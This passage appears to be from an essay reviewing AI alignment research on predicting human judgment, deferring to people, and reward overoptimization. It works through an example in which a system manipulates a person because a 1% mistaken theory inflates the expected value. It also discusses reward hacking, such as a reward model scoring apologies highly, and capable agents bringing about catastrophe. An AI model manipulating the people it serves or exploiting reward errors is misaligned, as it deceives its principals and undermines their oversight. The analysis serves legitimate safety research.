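One answer is that people can notice when a case is strange and reason about it explicitly. This has served them well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubts that the check would hold against a powerful search for arguments that defeat it. That is plausible, but researchers have not measured how often human judgment fails in this way. The claim also assumes a standard by which the arbitrary answers are wrong, and it is unclear what that standard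 would be other than the person's own further judgment.

A system could also change the judge. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this can happen even when the system is almost certain of what a person wants. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to her real goals and 1% to a mistaken theory that she values whatever she is manipulated into choosing. Leaving her alone is worth 10 in either case, while manipulating her is worth 8 under her real goals and 500 under the mistaken theory. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 500, or about 12.9, which is more than 10, so the system manipulates her.

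### Asking and deferring instead of extrapolating

The opposing view is that a system should detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them, rather than try to predict people's judgments of everything in advance. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings and that no reward function fixed at the start could handle it.

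Recognizing unfamiliar plans would need much less extrapolation than predicting how residents would judge them. In the council's example, the system could do well by leaving out the ten unfamiliar plans, but it has to detect them reliably. If it misses one of the ten, it will choose that plan about a quarter of the time, and the average value of its choice will fall from 2.9 to about 2.3.

Asking residents can work without any detector. If the system shows its ten highest-scoring plans to enough residents to learn their real approval, and picks the one they like best, the chosen plan is worth more than 3 on average, close to the best possible 3.24, because the residents reject the overrated plans. This works only if residents can judge the plans reliably before the council adopts one, and Dai's argument gives a reason to doubt that they can when a plan is very strange.

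The case for caution grows stronger as systems become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will bring about a catastrophe. The paper assumes that most possible outcomes are far worse than the present one, so specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information about people's preferences. An unskilled agent is harmless because it cannot reach those outcomes. For instance, software that makes random changes to an electricity grid's code would struggle to get a single change accepted. The paper also proves that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable results. The theorem concerns fixed objectives, so it does not show that a system that keeps consulting people would fail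 in the same way.

Deferring can also cause problems. The agent that needs an absent collaborator's protected file cannot ask about it, and leaving the file alone may ruin the project. A system that asks about every slightly unusual case would save people little work.

### What the predictor must supply

A predictor for a system that asks and defers has three main requirements:

- Calibrated uncertainty: when it says that 80% of residents will approve, it should be right about 80%, including for the options that a search selects.
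- Detection of novelty: it should recognize cases that its data do not cover.
- Fresh human data: people must keep judging new options, and the predictor must learn from their answers.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see where their predictions differ. The models fitted to the judge's fines, for example, give widely different predictions for an accident with fifty victims, which would be a good reason to ask her. But models can all make the same mistake. A hundred random forests trained on the noise file would all predict a judgment against the New Year's party.

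Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models, or scoring uncertain responses pessimistically, reduced overoptimization. In one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that combining models does not eliminate overoptimization. The evidence is less encouraging for moral judgments, because GPT-5's stated confidence did not predict its errors.

Uncertainty estimates have been more successful as a guide to which questions to ask. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model as people's choices came in and used its uncertainty to select informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 human labels, their method matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. The method combined several changes, so the uncertainty estimates explain only part of the gain. The estimates also don't need to be accurate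 in wholly unfamiliar cases to help choose questions.

There is less evidence on detecting novelty. Plaut notes that researchers have studied it widely for tasks such as image classification, but less for systems that act. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The trained model's internal activity differed noticeably between eight responses that exploited reward errors and eight normal ones. This is promising, but sixteen examples are too few to estimate how often this signal would miss a new kind of exploit. A detector that measures novelty by wording could also overlook cases like the shaving of the elder's beard.

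Fresh human data addresses the problem most directly, because people judge the options the search has found. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the last.

A system can learn more from the same number of answers if it chooses its questions well. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) presents a method that directs questions to the uncertain comparisons that matter most for improving the system's choices. The paper proves that over T rounds the system's total shortfall from the best choices grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a setting that the designer chooses. With β = 1, people must answer eight times as many questions to halve the bound on the average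 shortfall per round. The proof assumes that people's preferences stay the same, so if residents come to tolerate noise until midnight, some of the old answers will mislead the system and it will have to ask again.
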